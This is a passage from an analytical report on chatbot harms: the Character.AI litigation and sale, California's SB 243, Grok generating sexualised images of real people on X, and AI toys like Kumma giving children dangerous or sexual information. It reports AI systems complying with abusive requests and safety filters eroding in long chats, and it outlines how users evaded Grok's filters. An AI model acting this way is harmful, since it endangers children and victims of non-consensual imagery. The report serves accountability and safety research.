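Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was invented and first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology. She also alleged that the app could not have existed without computing hardware Google provided through its cloud service. The judge decided that these allegations were enough to proceed. It would not have been enough to allege only that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had already made public.

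The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted wrongdoing. According to Garcia, Google's own staff had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the model Shazeer and De Freitas worked on there, and in 2021 the company refused to release it to the public because of safety and fairness concerns. If Google knew of the risk and then tailored its services to the needs of the app's maker, it did more than supply a routine service. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google as saying that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it did not design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

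Not every company that supplies a model has reason to be alarmed by the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman stresses the complicated history between Google and Character AI. Google had employed the start-up's founders, provided it with cloud services, and in 2024 licensed its technology and hired the founders back. An ordinary model provider may never have met the people who build on its API. But such a provider plainly supplies a component, which Google denied doing, so a plaintiff would have one less thing to prove.

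In early 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide, including Garcia's, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, whether its design caused the death, or whether Google had supplied a component. The settlement also left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Other judges can follow the reasoning in the May 2025 ruling, but an early ruling by one trial court doesn't bind them.

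### California's SB 243 and the other states

Lawsuits like Garcia's come after the harm and can take years, but California has also set duties in advance. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss sensitive subjects, and some voice-controlled speakers.

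The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California.

| What the operator must do | When |
|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled |
| Maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with crisis referrals | For all users |
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI, and by default repeat this with a reminder to take a break at least every three hours | For users it knows are minors |
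| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the user to engage in sexually explicit conduct | For users it knows are minors |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | For all users |
| Report its crisis referrals and protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Every year from 1 July 2027 |

The operator is a sensible choice because it controls the parts of the service these duties concern. Suppose a small company builds a companion app on a rented model. The model provider receives text through its API but may not know that the user is 14 or has been chatting for three hours. The small company can know both and show a reminder on the screen. A provider that runs its own companion service, as Character.AI did, is also the operator. The drawback is that a small company can't retrain a rented model that handles suicide badly, so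 it has to add its own classifiers or find another supplier.

Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They have to show that the violation caused the injury, but their case is simpler than Garcia's because they don't have to prove that the app is a product or trace a harmful reply to a defective component.

SB 243 requires much less than Character.AI's ban. It sets no limit on chat time, and the reminder it requires every three hours is a mild response to attachment to a chatbot. Its rule on sexual content covers images and direct encouragement, so romantic role-play in text could fall outside it. A later bill by the same senator, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*, dealt with this rule. Industry groups including TechNet opposed the bill.

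The extra protection for minors also applies only if the operator knows the user's age. SB 243 as enacted does not require operators to check, so a company may have fewer duties if it avoids finding out. The annual reports will count the crisis referrals that operators issued but omit the cases in which a user needed one and did not get it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that general-purpose chatbots may be hard to classify, so it is not always clear whom the legislation covers. The exclusion for productivity tools applies only to bots with no other use, but ChatGPT can both help with spreadsheets and remember a user and talk about their loneliness.

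New York already had a similar law, which requires companion services to respond to suicidal users and regularly remind people that they are not talking to a human. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by legislators across the country by August 2026, many with age checks, content restrictions or bans, and warns that they could create a patchwork of rules that is hard for companies to follow. States have also used older laws. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Kentucky alleges that the app's design elicits emotional attachment and that its weak safeguards harmed minors, in breach of consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

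### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its business up for sale. Besides the app, it was offering users' chats and personal information. Hong reports that this data included the internal risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, which might once have helped to protect a suicidal teenager.

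Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, arguing that state law bars selling chats that users wrote as minors and that nobody can take over the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Its initial $10 million agreement put no privacy limits on its use of the data. A judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was backing the bidder.

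On 2 December Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its app with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Smirks and Pangs promised to maintain the app's safety and privacy standards, and Character.AI said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

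That exclusion is an improvement, but it depends on accurate age checks. The sale would still transfer the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult, unless Character.AI had identified the user as a minor. A user who has turned 18 since the ban may also have an adult account that contains conversations from childhood, which the attorneys general specifically wanted to protect. The bankruptcy court planned to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

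## Grok and sexualised images of real people

From late December 2025, users of X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had xAI's chatbot Grok edit photographs of real people, some apparently children, into sexualised images. Character.AI and Meta had restricted their chatbots to protect users, whereas most of the people in Grok's images had not requested them. xAI restricted this use of Grok on X within about two weeks, but researchers still found such images there in February and March 2026. The January restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

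### How the images spread

Grok has its own account on X. Users can tag it in a reply to ask a question or request an image, and the answer appears publicly in the same thread. xAI added image editing in December 2025, and users were soon asking Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the New York Times, reported that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

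Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions as well as image requests. Bouchaud also describes teenagers, mostly girls, who posted photos of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then replied asking for sexualised versions, and Grok produced them.

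### Estimates of scale

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh's count of the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated the total from a random sample.

| Estimate | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | A Google model labelled them, with a manual check of 100 | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
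| Oh, in Bloomberg | Grok's posts over 24 hours in early January | A count of suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with a manual check of a selection | At least 41% showed sexualised women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 from about 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis, scaled up to all images | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including some 23,000 of children |

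The two largest estimates differ partly because the Times counted only women, while CCDH counted men, women and children. CCDH also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Oh's hourly rate would give about 1.4 million images over nine days, so a total above a million seems fairly certain.

The number of images made without consent is less certain. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, and some users, like Musk, wanted pictures of themselves. The estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from an edited picture adds more doubt. The 23,000 figure is the middle of that range, though some later accounts give it as a minimum.

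Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and a court dismissed the case. That history is little reason to distrust CCDH's estimate, since the Times found more than a million images using its own data and methods.

### What xAI changed in January

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. This reduced the number of images considerably, and payment details probably make an abusive user easier to identify. But subscribers could still generate the same kinds of images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

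According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X next restricted the editing feature on 14 January. It announced that nobody, including subscribers, could any longer prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X blocked edited images of this kind worldwide but blocked newly generated ones only where they were illegal.

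To block an edit, the system has to detect whether the photo shows a real person and whether the result would be revealing, and it can get either wrong. The block by country also depends on the user's location, which people can disguise. Even when the location is correct, the feed is worldwide, so users in other countries can see an image that someone generated where doing so is legal.

X was slower to deal with images that Grok had already posted. Engadget reports that on 15 January CCDH could still reach 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample.

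### What researchers found afterwards

According to AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10% by 13–14 January. Most of the fall came before or just as X announced the block on edits, which suggests that the paywall or an unannounced change caused it. In the following week, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

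The best later evidence comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 where a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

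The drop from 53% to 3% exaggerates the improvement, because Bouchaud counted anyone in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Their figure may also be a little low, since the images in another 1,436 conversations had disappeared before the analysis, some perhaps because X removed them. But even if all of those had been sexualised images of real people, the share would have been just under 6%. The 3% is a share of all image conversations, so it doesn't show how often Grok refused a bad request.

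The confirmed cases help explain why a filter would miss some of them. Many users asked for a small change to clothing, pose or background that looked innocent by itself, and some supplied a second picture instead of describing what they wanted. Fontana and colleagues conclude that a safeguard has to check the whole conversation, including the pictures. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about safeguards for users in distress.

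Suspending repeat users was a simpler measure that could also have helped, even if X had not improved its image filter. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users for more than half. Some suspended users would presumably have opened new accounts.

*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) reported that an investigation had again found explicit images on Grok.

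### Grok on X, in its own app and through the API

xAI offered Grok in several places, and the January measures covered only one of them.

| Where people used Grok | Who sees a new image | Did the January block apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X | Anyone who reads the thread | Yes |
| Grok's app and website | The user, unless they share it | No |
| Other companies' products, through xAI's API | The users of that product | The announcement covered only Grok's account on X |

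The difference was partly deliberate. In August 2025 xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that let users generate adult content, including full nudity. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from Grok outside X and found that most of the material showed nudity or sexual activity. The set also contained deepfakes of politicians and images of people who might be minors, which AI Forensics passed on to the French authorities. Outsiders can see only the private conversations that become accessible, so the sample does not show how common such images were in the app. The Internet Watch Foundation, which looks for child abuse images online, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

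A user whose request was refused on X could therefore open the app, make a more explicit image and post it on X manually. Applying the same block in the app would have closed that route. xAI could still have allowed adult images of invented people there while refusing those of real people.

There is less evidence about the API. A block on Grok's X account, like a setting in ChatGPT, does not automatically apply to products that other companies build on the same model.

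### Why a public reply feed carries a different risk

Someone who wanted a sexualised image of a real person used to need a suitable tool, a photo of the victim, a private place to generate the image and somewhere to publish it. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok on X combined these in one reply. The photo was already on the platform, and Grok generated and published the image at the same time.

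This removes the user's chance to reconsider before sharing the picture. It also puts the image under the victim's own post, where her friends and followers will see it, so the request can be a way to harass her even if the picture is fairly mild. Other users see that the request worked and can copy it, which may partly explain why the number of images grew so quickly after Musk's post.

Users of a private tool can make more explicit images with nobody watching, and the victim may learn of them only when someone shares them. Researchers could measure the abuse on X because it was public, although Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch's research into sexual deepfakes on the platform.

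X also knew whether the person asking for an edit had posted the photo, information that a private tool usually lacks. It could have refused edits of other people's photos, or shown the result only to the requester. Either rule would have blocked many harmless jokes, and a determined user could have saved the photo and uploaded it again. But either would have stopped the easiest form of abuse without relying on a filter to classify images as revealing.

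### Whether the user is responsible

On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. Under xAI's terms of service, users also "own and are responsible for" what Grok produces for them. X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

This is partly right. The user chooses the victim and makes the request, and since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal in Britain to create such an image or ask for one. Cases are also concentrated among a few accounts, which suggests that action against individual users could prevent many of them.

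AI Forensics argues that xAI could have foreseen that people would use Grok to make sexualised images of real people, because Grok fulfilled simple, direct requests and users did not have to trick it. xAI also could not blame an outside company for how X used its model, because X and xAI had the same owner.

The comparison with uploading is the weakest part of Musk's argument. An illegal picture that someone uploads already exists, so the platform can at best remove it quickly. Grok made the pictures itself, so xAI could have refused the requests before there was anything to remove. xAI blocked bikini edits in January, which shows that it could have refused many of these requests from the start.

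Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She also points to a lawsuit in which plaintiffs allege that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails".

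### Investigations and national blocks

Malaysia and Indonesia took the bluntest approach and had blocked Grok by 12 January. A country can block Grok without ruling on any particular image, but doing so also prevents harmless uses such as checking facts. It does little to protect a Malaysian woman if someone in another country edits her photo. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January.

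Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows it to fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate illegal images that people made privately in the standalone Grok. It could only consider whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began a separate investigation of both X and xAI, including how xAI developed Grok.

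Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). By October it had made no findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that on 14 October the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content. By then X had fixed a fault, not directly related to the reports about Grok, that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

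The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok and opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. More than ten months later, the investigation had produced no decision. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving a built-in chatbot out of their reports.

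### The EU ban on nudification systems

In July 2026 the EU also added a ban on "nudification" systems to its AI Act, and the ban has applied since 2 December. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission had not proposed the ban in November 2025. The Council and the European Parliament added it after the Grok case.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording of the ban, which covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

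A provider may not put a system on the EU market if making such material is its purpose. The ban can also cover a general-purpose system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct reported misuse. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

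A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so most individual users of Grok would be subject to national criminal law instead.

The ban fills a gap because it applies to the AI system wherever people use it. AI Forensics had warned in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's app and website, so xAI could keep harmful features there while regulators concentrated on X. The ban now seems clearly to cover a tool that readily creates undressed images of real people, even when people use it privately.

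It is less clear whether the ban covers the bikini edits that started the scandal. A bikini normally covers a person's intimate parts, and the law exempts edits that neither expose more of them nor change a sexually explicit act. Many of the images from January might therefore be legal, however humiliating they were. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and these may settle which edits are banned.

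Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. Early evidence gives her some support. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the ban, but Shultz, Heumann and colleagues had already found in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) that most of the harm comes from small sites, often outside the EU. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have legal duties, since regulators can reach those businesses more easily than an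 anonymous site owner abroad.

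## Toys built on other companies' models

xAI trained Grok, and the same owner ran X, so no outside company shared the blame for the images. AI toys usually involve at least two companies, one that trains the model and one that puts it inside a teddy bear, and each can leave children's safety to the other. The best-documented case is Kumma, a $99 bear from FoloToy, a company based in Singapore. In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, reported that Kumma had told testers where to find knives and had talked about sex in detail. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the bear used, suspended FoloToy, but it is unclear whether Kumma stopped using OpenAI's models for long.

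### What Kumma told its testers

An AI toy sends a child's words over the internet to a general-purpose model and plays the model's reply through a speaker. Older talking toys were more predictable. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *TOYLAND REPORT 2025* (2025) describes Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015, which chose its answers from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. A model composes a new answer each time, so the toymaker can't approve every line in advance.

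PIRG bought four toys but could test only three because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. One of the three is Curio's Grok, a plush rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name.

| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketed for | Ages 3 to 12 | Ages 5 to 10 | No age range given |
| Where to find dangerous objects | Mostly refused, but suggested where to find plastic bags | Mostly refused, but suggested where to find plastic bags and matches | Suggested where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
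| Sex, drugs and violence in short chats | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the child to a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| The same subjects in long chats | Kept to its limits | Remembered too little for a long chat | Discussed sex in detail |

Kumma's owners could choose its model through a web page. With the default, GPT-4o, the bear told testers where to find all four kinds of object. With Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it explained how to light a match. Kumma could therefore give a child dangerous information with either model. PIRG published these answers as examples and did not compare the two models on the same questions, so they don't show which was safer.

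In both cases the bear gave the information along with a warning, such as advice to ask an adult. This is reasonable when an adult asks about a risky job at home, but a four-year-old may remember where the knives are and forget the warning.

### Why the filters weakened

The worst replies came in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, with Kumma running on GPT-4o. When a tester mentioned one sexual subject, the bear would explain it, introduce others, and ask which sounded most fun. PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. But the bear did much of the escalating, so a child who repeated one word from the playground could have ended up in a similar conversation.

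After half an hour discussing dating, a sexual question is only a small step from the previous exchange, and the model's next answer also builds on its earlier ones. PIRG cites OpenAI's August 2025 admission that safety training can weaken in long conversations. FoloToy therefore sold the bear with a default model whose provider had publicly described this weakness.

The other two toys avoided the problem in different ways. Miko 3 retained almost nothing between prompts. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, the toy could not answer. This makes Miko 3 less engaging, but, like clearing Bing's conversations, it leaves the model no long exchange to continue. Curio's Grok kept track of the conversation. It readily discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology with a user presented as a five-year-old, but refused to give the child's imaginary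 warrior a weapon.

PIRG could not determine which models Curio used. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so its rocket may well use an OpenAI model too. If it does, most of the difference between the rocket and the bear probably comes from what each toymaker added.

### Suspension, audit and return

In mid-November OpenAI announced that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, which forbid using its services to endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. Suspension is the strongest action a provider can take against a builder, because it affects every toy the builder runs on the provider's models. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations, but it suspended FoloToy only after outsiders had bought the Kumma bear and published their results. Kumma already worked with Mistral's model, so it could still work without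 OpenAI's.

FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and its other AI toys. OpenAI could not have ordered this, because a provider controls access to its model but not sales of the products that use it. FoloToy then carried out what it called a "full week" of review and testing, and announced better content moderation and new safety rules, which it applied through its cloud system. Because the toys depend on the internet, FoloToy could presumably change the behaviour of those it had already sold, whereas a company that finds lead in its paint has to recall its toys.

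Combs (2025) reports that PIRG acknowledged FoloToy's changes but had larger concerns about the industry. A week is very little time to test a toy that gives different answers to the same question, especially when the failures appear in hour-long conversations.

Sales resumed before the end of November. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy's web page offered GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI had released that month. Landymore inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension, but neither company answered when asked.

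OpenAI later contradicted that inference. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI told PIRG, for its March 2026 report, that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1. The claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened an account under another name or reached the model through an intermediary.

If FoloToy did regain access to OpenAI's models, the suspension failed much as OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge shooter did when the shooter used a second account. If FoloToy was only pretending to offer GPT-5.1, the suspension worked, but the company misled parents about which models they could choose. Neither parents nor researchers who want to know whether a new model made the bear safer can tell which happened. PIRG wants toymakers to disclose their models and let outside researchers test toys before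 they go on sale, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

### Too young for the chatbot but not for the toy

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT. It told PIRG that no one under 13 may use any of its models, yet it lets toymakers build products for young children on them. In 2025 it announced a partnership with Mattel, which makes Barbie and Fisher-Price toys. When PIRG asked about this, OpenAI cited its usage policies, which require developers to keep minors safe, and the tools it gives them for detecting harmful content.

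There is a sensible argument for treating toys differently from ChatGPT, which has to answer almost anything. A toymaker can restrict the same model to stories and games, remove its memory and check every reply. A five-year-old may be safer with a toy limited in this way than with a parent's ChatGPT account. Curio and Miko had evidently taken some of these steps, and PIRG found their toys more suitable for children than chatbots made for adults.

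The argument works only if the builder is careful, and providers know little about who the builders are. For its March 2026 report, PIRG signed up as a developer with five providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic, which does not allow minors to use its own chatbot, was the only one to ask what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

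Google has the strictest written rule, which forbids developers from using its AI in products for minors. But PIRG found at least five toys advertised online as running on Google's Gemini models. Some of the sellers may have been lying, but Google could find the same advertisements and ask them which model their toys use.

OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. PIRG tested only the sign-up process, so its results don't show how well this later monitoring works. If a form asked developers whether they make children's products, some could lie, but the provider would still have a list of those that said yes and could test their products itself. Park (2026), PIRG's president, argues that providers should not hand child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about".

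### OpenAI's safety policies for teenagers' products

Three weeks after PIRG's report on vetting, OpenAI gave builders some more help. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), published on 24 March, introduced ready-made safety policies on six subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviour
- dangerous activities and challenges
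- romantic or violent role-play
- age-restricted goods and services

OpenAI wrote the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier whose weights it has published. The classifier reads a written policy each time it runs, so the builder can change its behaviour by editing the text. Most other classifiers learn their categories in training, and a company has to retrain them to change the categories.

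The builder sends the classifier the policy as its standing instructions and the content to check as the user's message. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a good policy contains instructions, definitions, criteria for what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and short examples of borderline cases. The classifier reasons through the policy and returns a label, such as 1 for a violation and 0 for none. The builder can also ask it to name the rule and give a brief reason.

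If a child asks a toy how to light a match and the model drafts an explanation, the toymaker's software could send that draft to the classifier with the policy on dangerous activities. If the classifier returns 1, the toy tells the child to ask a grown-up instead of speaking the draft. The classifier only supplies the label, so the toymaker has to write the software that blocks the reply. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* tells builders to adapt each policy to their product and provides test examples to run before they release a change.

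Because the weights are public, a toymaker can run the classifier on its own servers and use it to check a model from any provider, including Mistral. OpenAI's guide warns that the classifier is slower and more expensive to run than a conventional one, and that a conventional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at its task. Checking several policies at once also makes it slightly less accurate. OpenAI itself screens content with small, fast classifiers and sends only the relevant part to the slower one. Speed matters in a talking toy because a child will notice a long pause.

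OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't guarantee or fully define teenagers' safety. They leave out some of the policies and safeguards that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI expects builders to add other measures, such as user controls and monitoring, because builders know their own products' risks best. FoloToy presumably knew its bear better than OpenAI did, but an outside group discovered which topics the bear would discuss after half an hour.

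The policies have two gaps when applied to toys. OpenAI wrote them for teenagers, so a toymaker would need much stricter versions for a five-year-old. A 15-year-old, for example, can reasonably ask where the matches are. The policies also concern content and do little about attachment. Miko 3 told one PIRG tester that it would feel "very sad" if they went away, and that statement would probably not violate any of the six policies. Everyone.ai, which advised OpenAI, wrote a separate policy on exclusivity and overreliance.

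### Later tests of toys

In January 2026 Common Sense Media tested Curio's Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". More than a quarter of the toys' replies were unsuitable for children, according to Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*. Testers probably ask riskier questions than most children, so a child at play would presumably hear fewer such replies.

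Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes worrying responses from AI toys. When a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, the toy suggested somewhere dangerous and added a reminder to be safe. Bondu told a tester where to find unsafe objects or chemicals at home and advised asking a grown-up, but it did not flag the question as a possible sign of self-harm. The toys also gave wrong answers about history and science, although their makers sell them as educational.

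Miko 3 had been one of the better toys in PIRG's test two months earlier. PIRG had asked about knives, drugs and sex, which a filter can recognise easily. A question about jumping is harder because it sounds like play, and the toy has to infer why it might be dangerous. A toy can therefore do well on forbidden subjects and still fail on an innocent-sounding question.

PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, *Trouble in Toyland*. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and helped testers find dangerous objects at home. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable the longer a conversation lasted, as Kumma's had a year earlier.

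By then, toymakers had had a year of publicity about long conversations and eight months to use OpenAI's free policies. Voluntary tools had evidently not reached every toymaker, or had not worked well enough. With two failures out of seven, the results also varied a lot between toys, and a parent in a shop cannot tell which kind they are buying.

In December 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published another test of the most popular chatbot toys. Jenny Radesky, who contributed to the test, said the toys' sycophantic features are harmful to child development, according to Marketplace's *Some AI toys may be unsafe for kids, report finds* (2026).

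### The case for AI toys

PIRG itself describes some possible benefits. It cites a study in which talking to a chatbot improved the class results of primary-school children learning English as a foreign language. A toy that can repeat a sentence twenty times could be useful to a child whose parents don't speak English.

Some AI toys also give parents more oversight than ChatGPT does. Curio stores transcripts of a child's conversations for 90 days so parents can read them, and says it promptly deletes the audio. Parents of a teenager on ChatGPT can get alerts but can't read the chats. Letting parents read everything is much easier to justify for a four-year-old than for a 16-year-old, although the toy sends a small child's words to several companies.

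The benefits are harder to defend when the toy presents itself as a friend, as all three toys PIRG could test did. When a researcher said they were leaving, Curio's Grok sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead, and Miko 3 once offered to come along. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) quotes Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay, who warns of "false trust and friendship" and of toys displacing time with other people.

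In a Common Sense Media poll, more than half of parents did not want AI toys to act as friends or provide emotional comfort, but nearly one in five did. A toymaker could satisfy most parents with a toy that teaches or tells stories and doesn't press the child to keep playing. No long-term studies show how these toys affect children, so their benefits and their harm to social development are still largely guesses.

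### Retailers withdraw the toys

On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon then removed toys from eight brands, including GoLabs, Alilo, Miko and Curio. Amazon says brands must now get its approval before selling AI toys and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay complained that Amazon had missed a few toys and had not explained how it would approve new ones.

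Walmart and Macy's also stopped selling AI toys, according to Wingfield's *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (2026). *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) describes a narrower withdrawal of two tested toys. At the start of December, eBay had not done the same, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026).

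A large shop can stop selling a toy whatever model the toy uses, whereas OpenAI could not stop FoloToy from selling toys that used other companies' models. Amazon's removals were also indiscriminate, since they included brands whose toys had mostly kept to their limits in PIRG's 2025 test. That is defensible while there is no agreed test for a safe AI toy, but it gives toymakers little reward for being careful. A shop also cannot stop a toymaker from selling directly to customers, and FoloToy was selling its Kumma bear from its own website when PIRG tested it.

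### California's pause and other laws

US privacy law requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect a child's data online, but it doesn't regulate what a toy may say to the child. A toy that calls itself a child's best friend may count as a companion chatbot under California's SB 243. The law would then require crisis referrals and reminders every three hours to take a break, though such reminders are not much use to a five-year-old.

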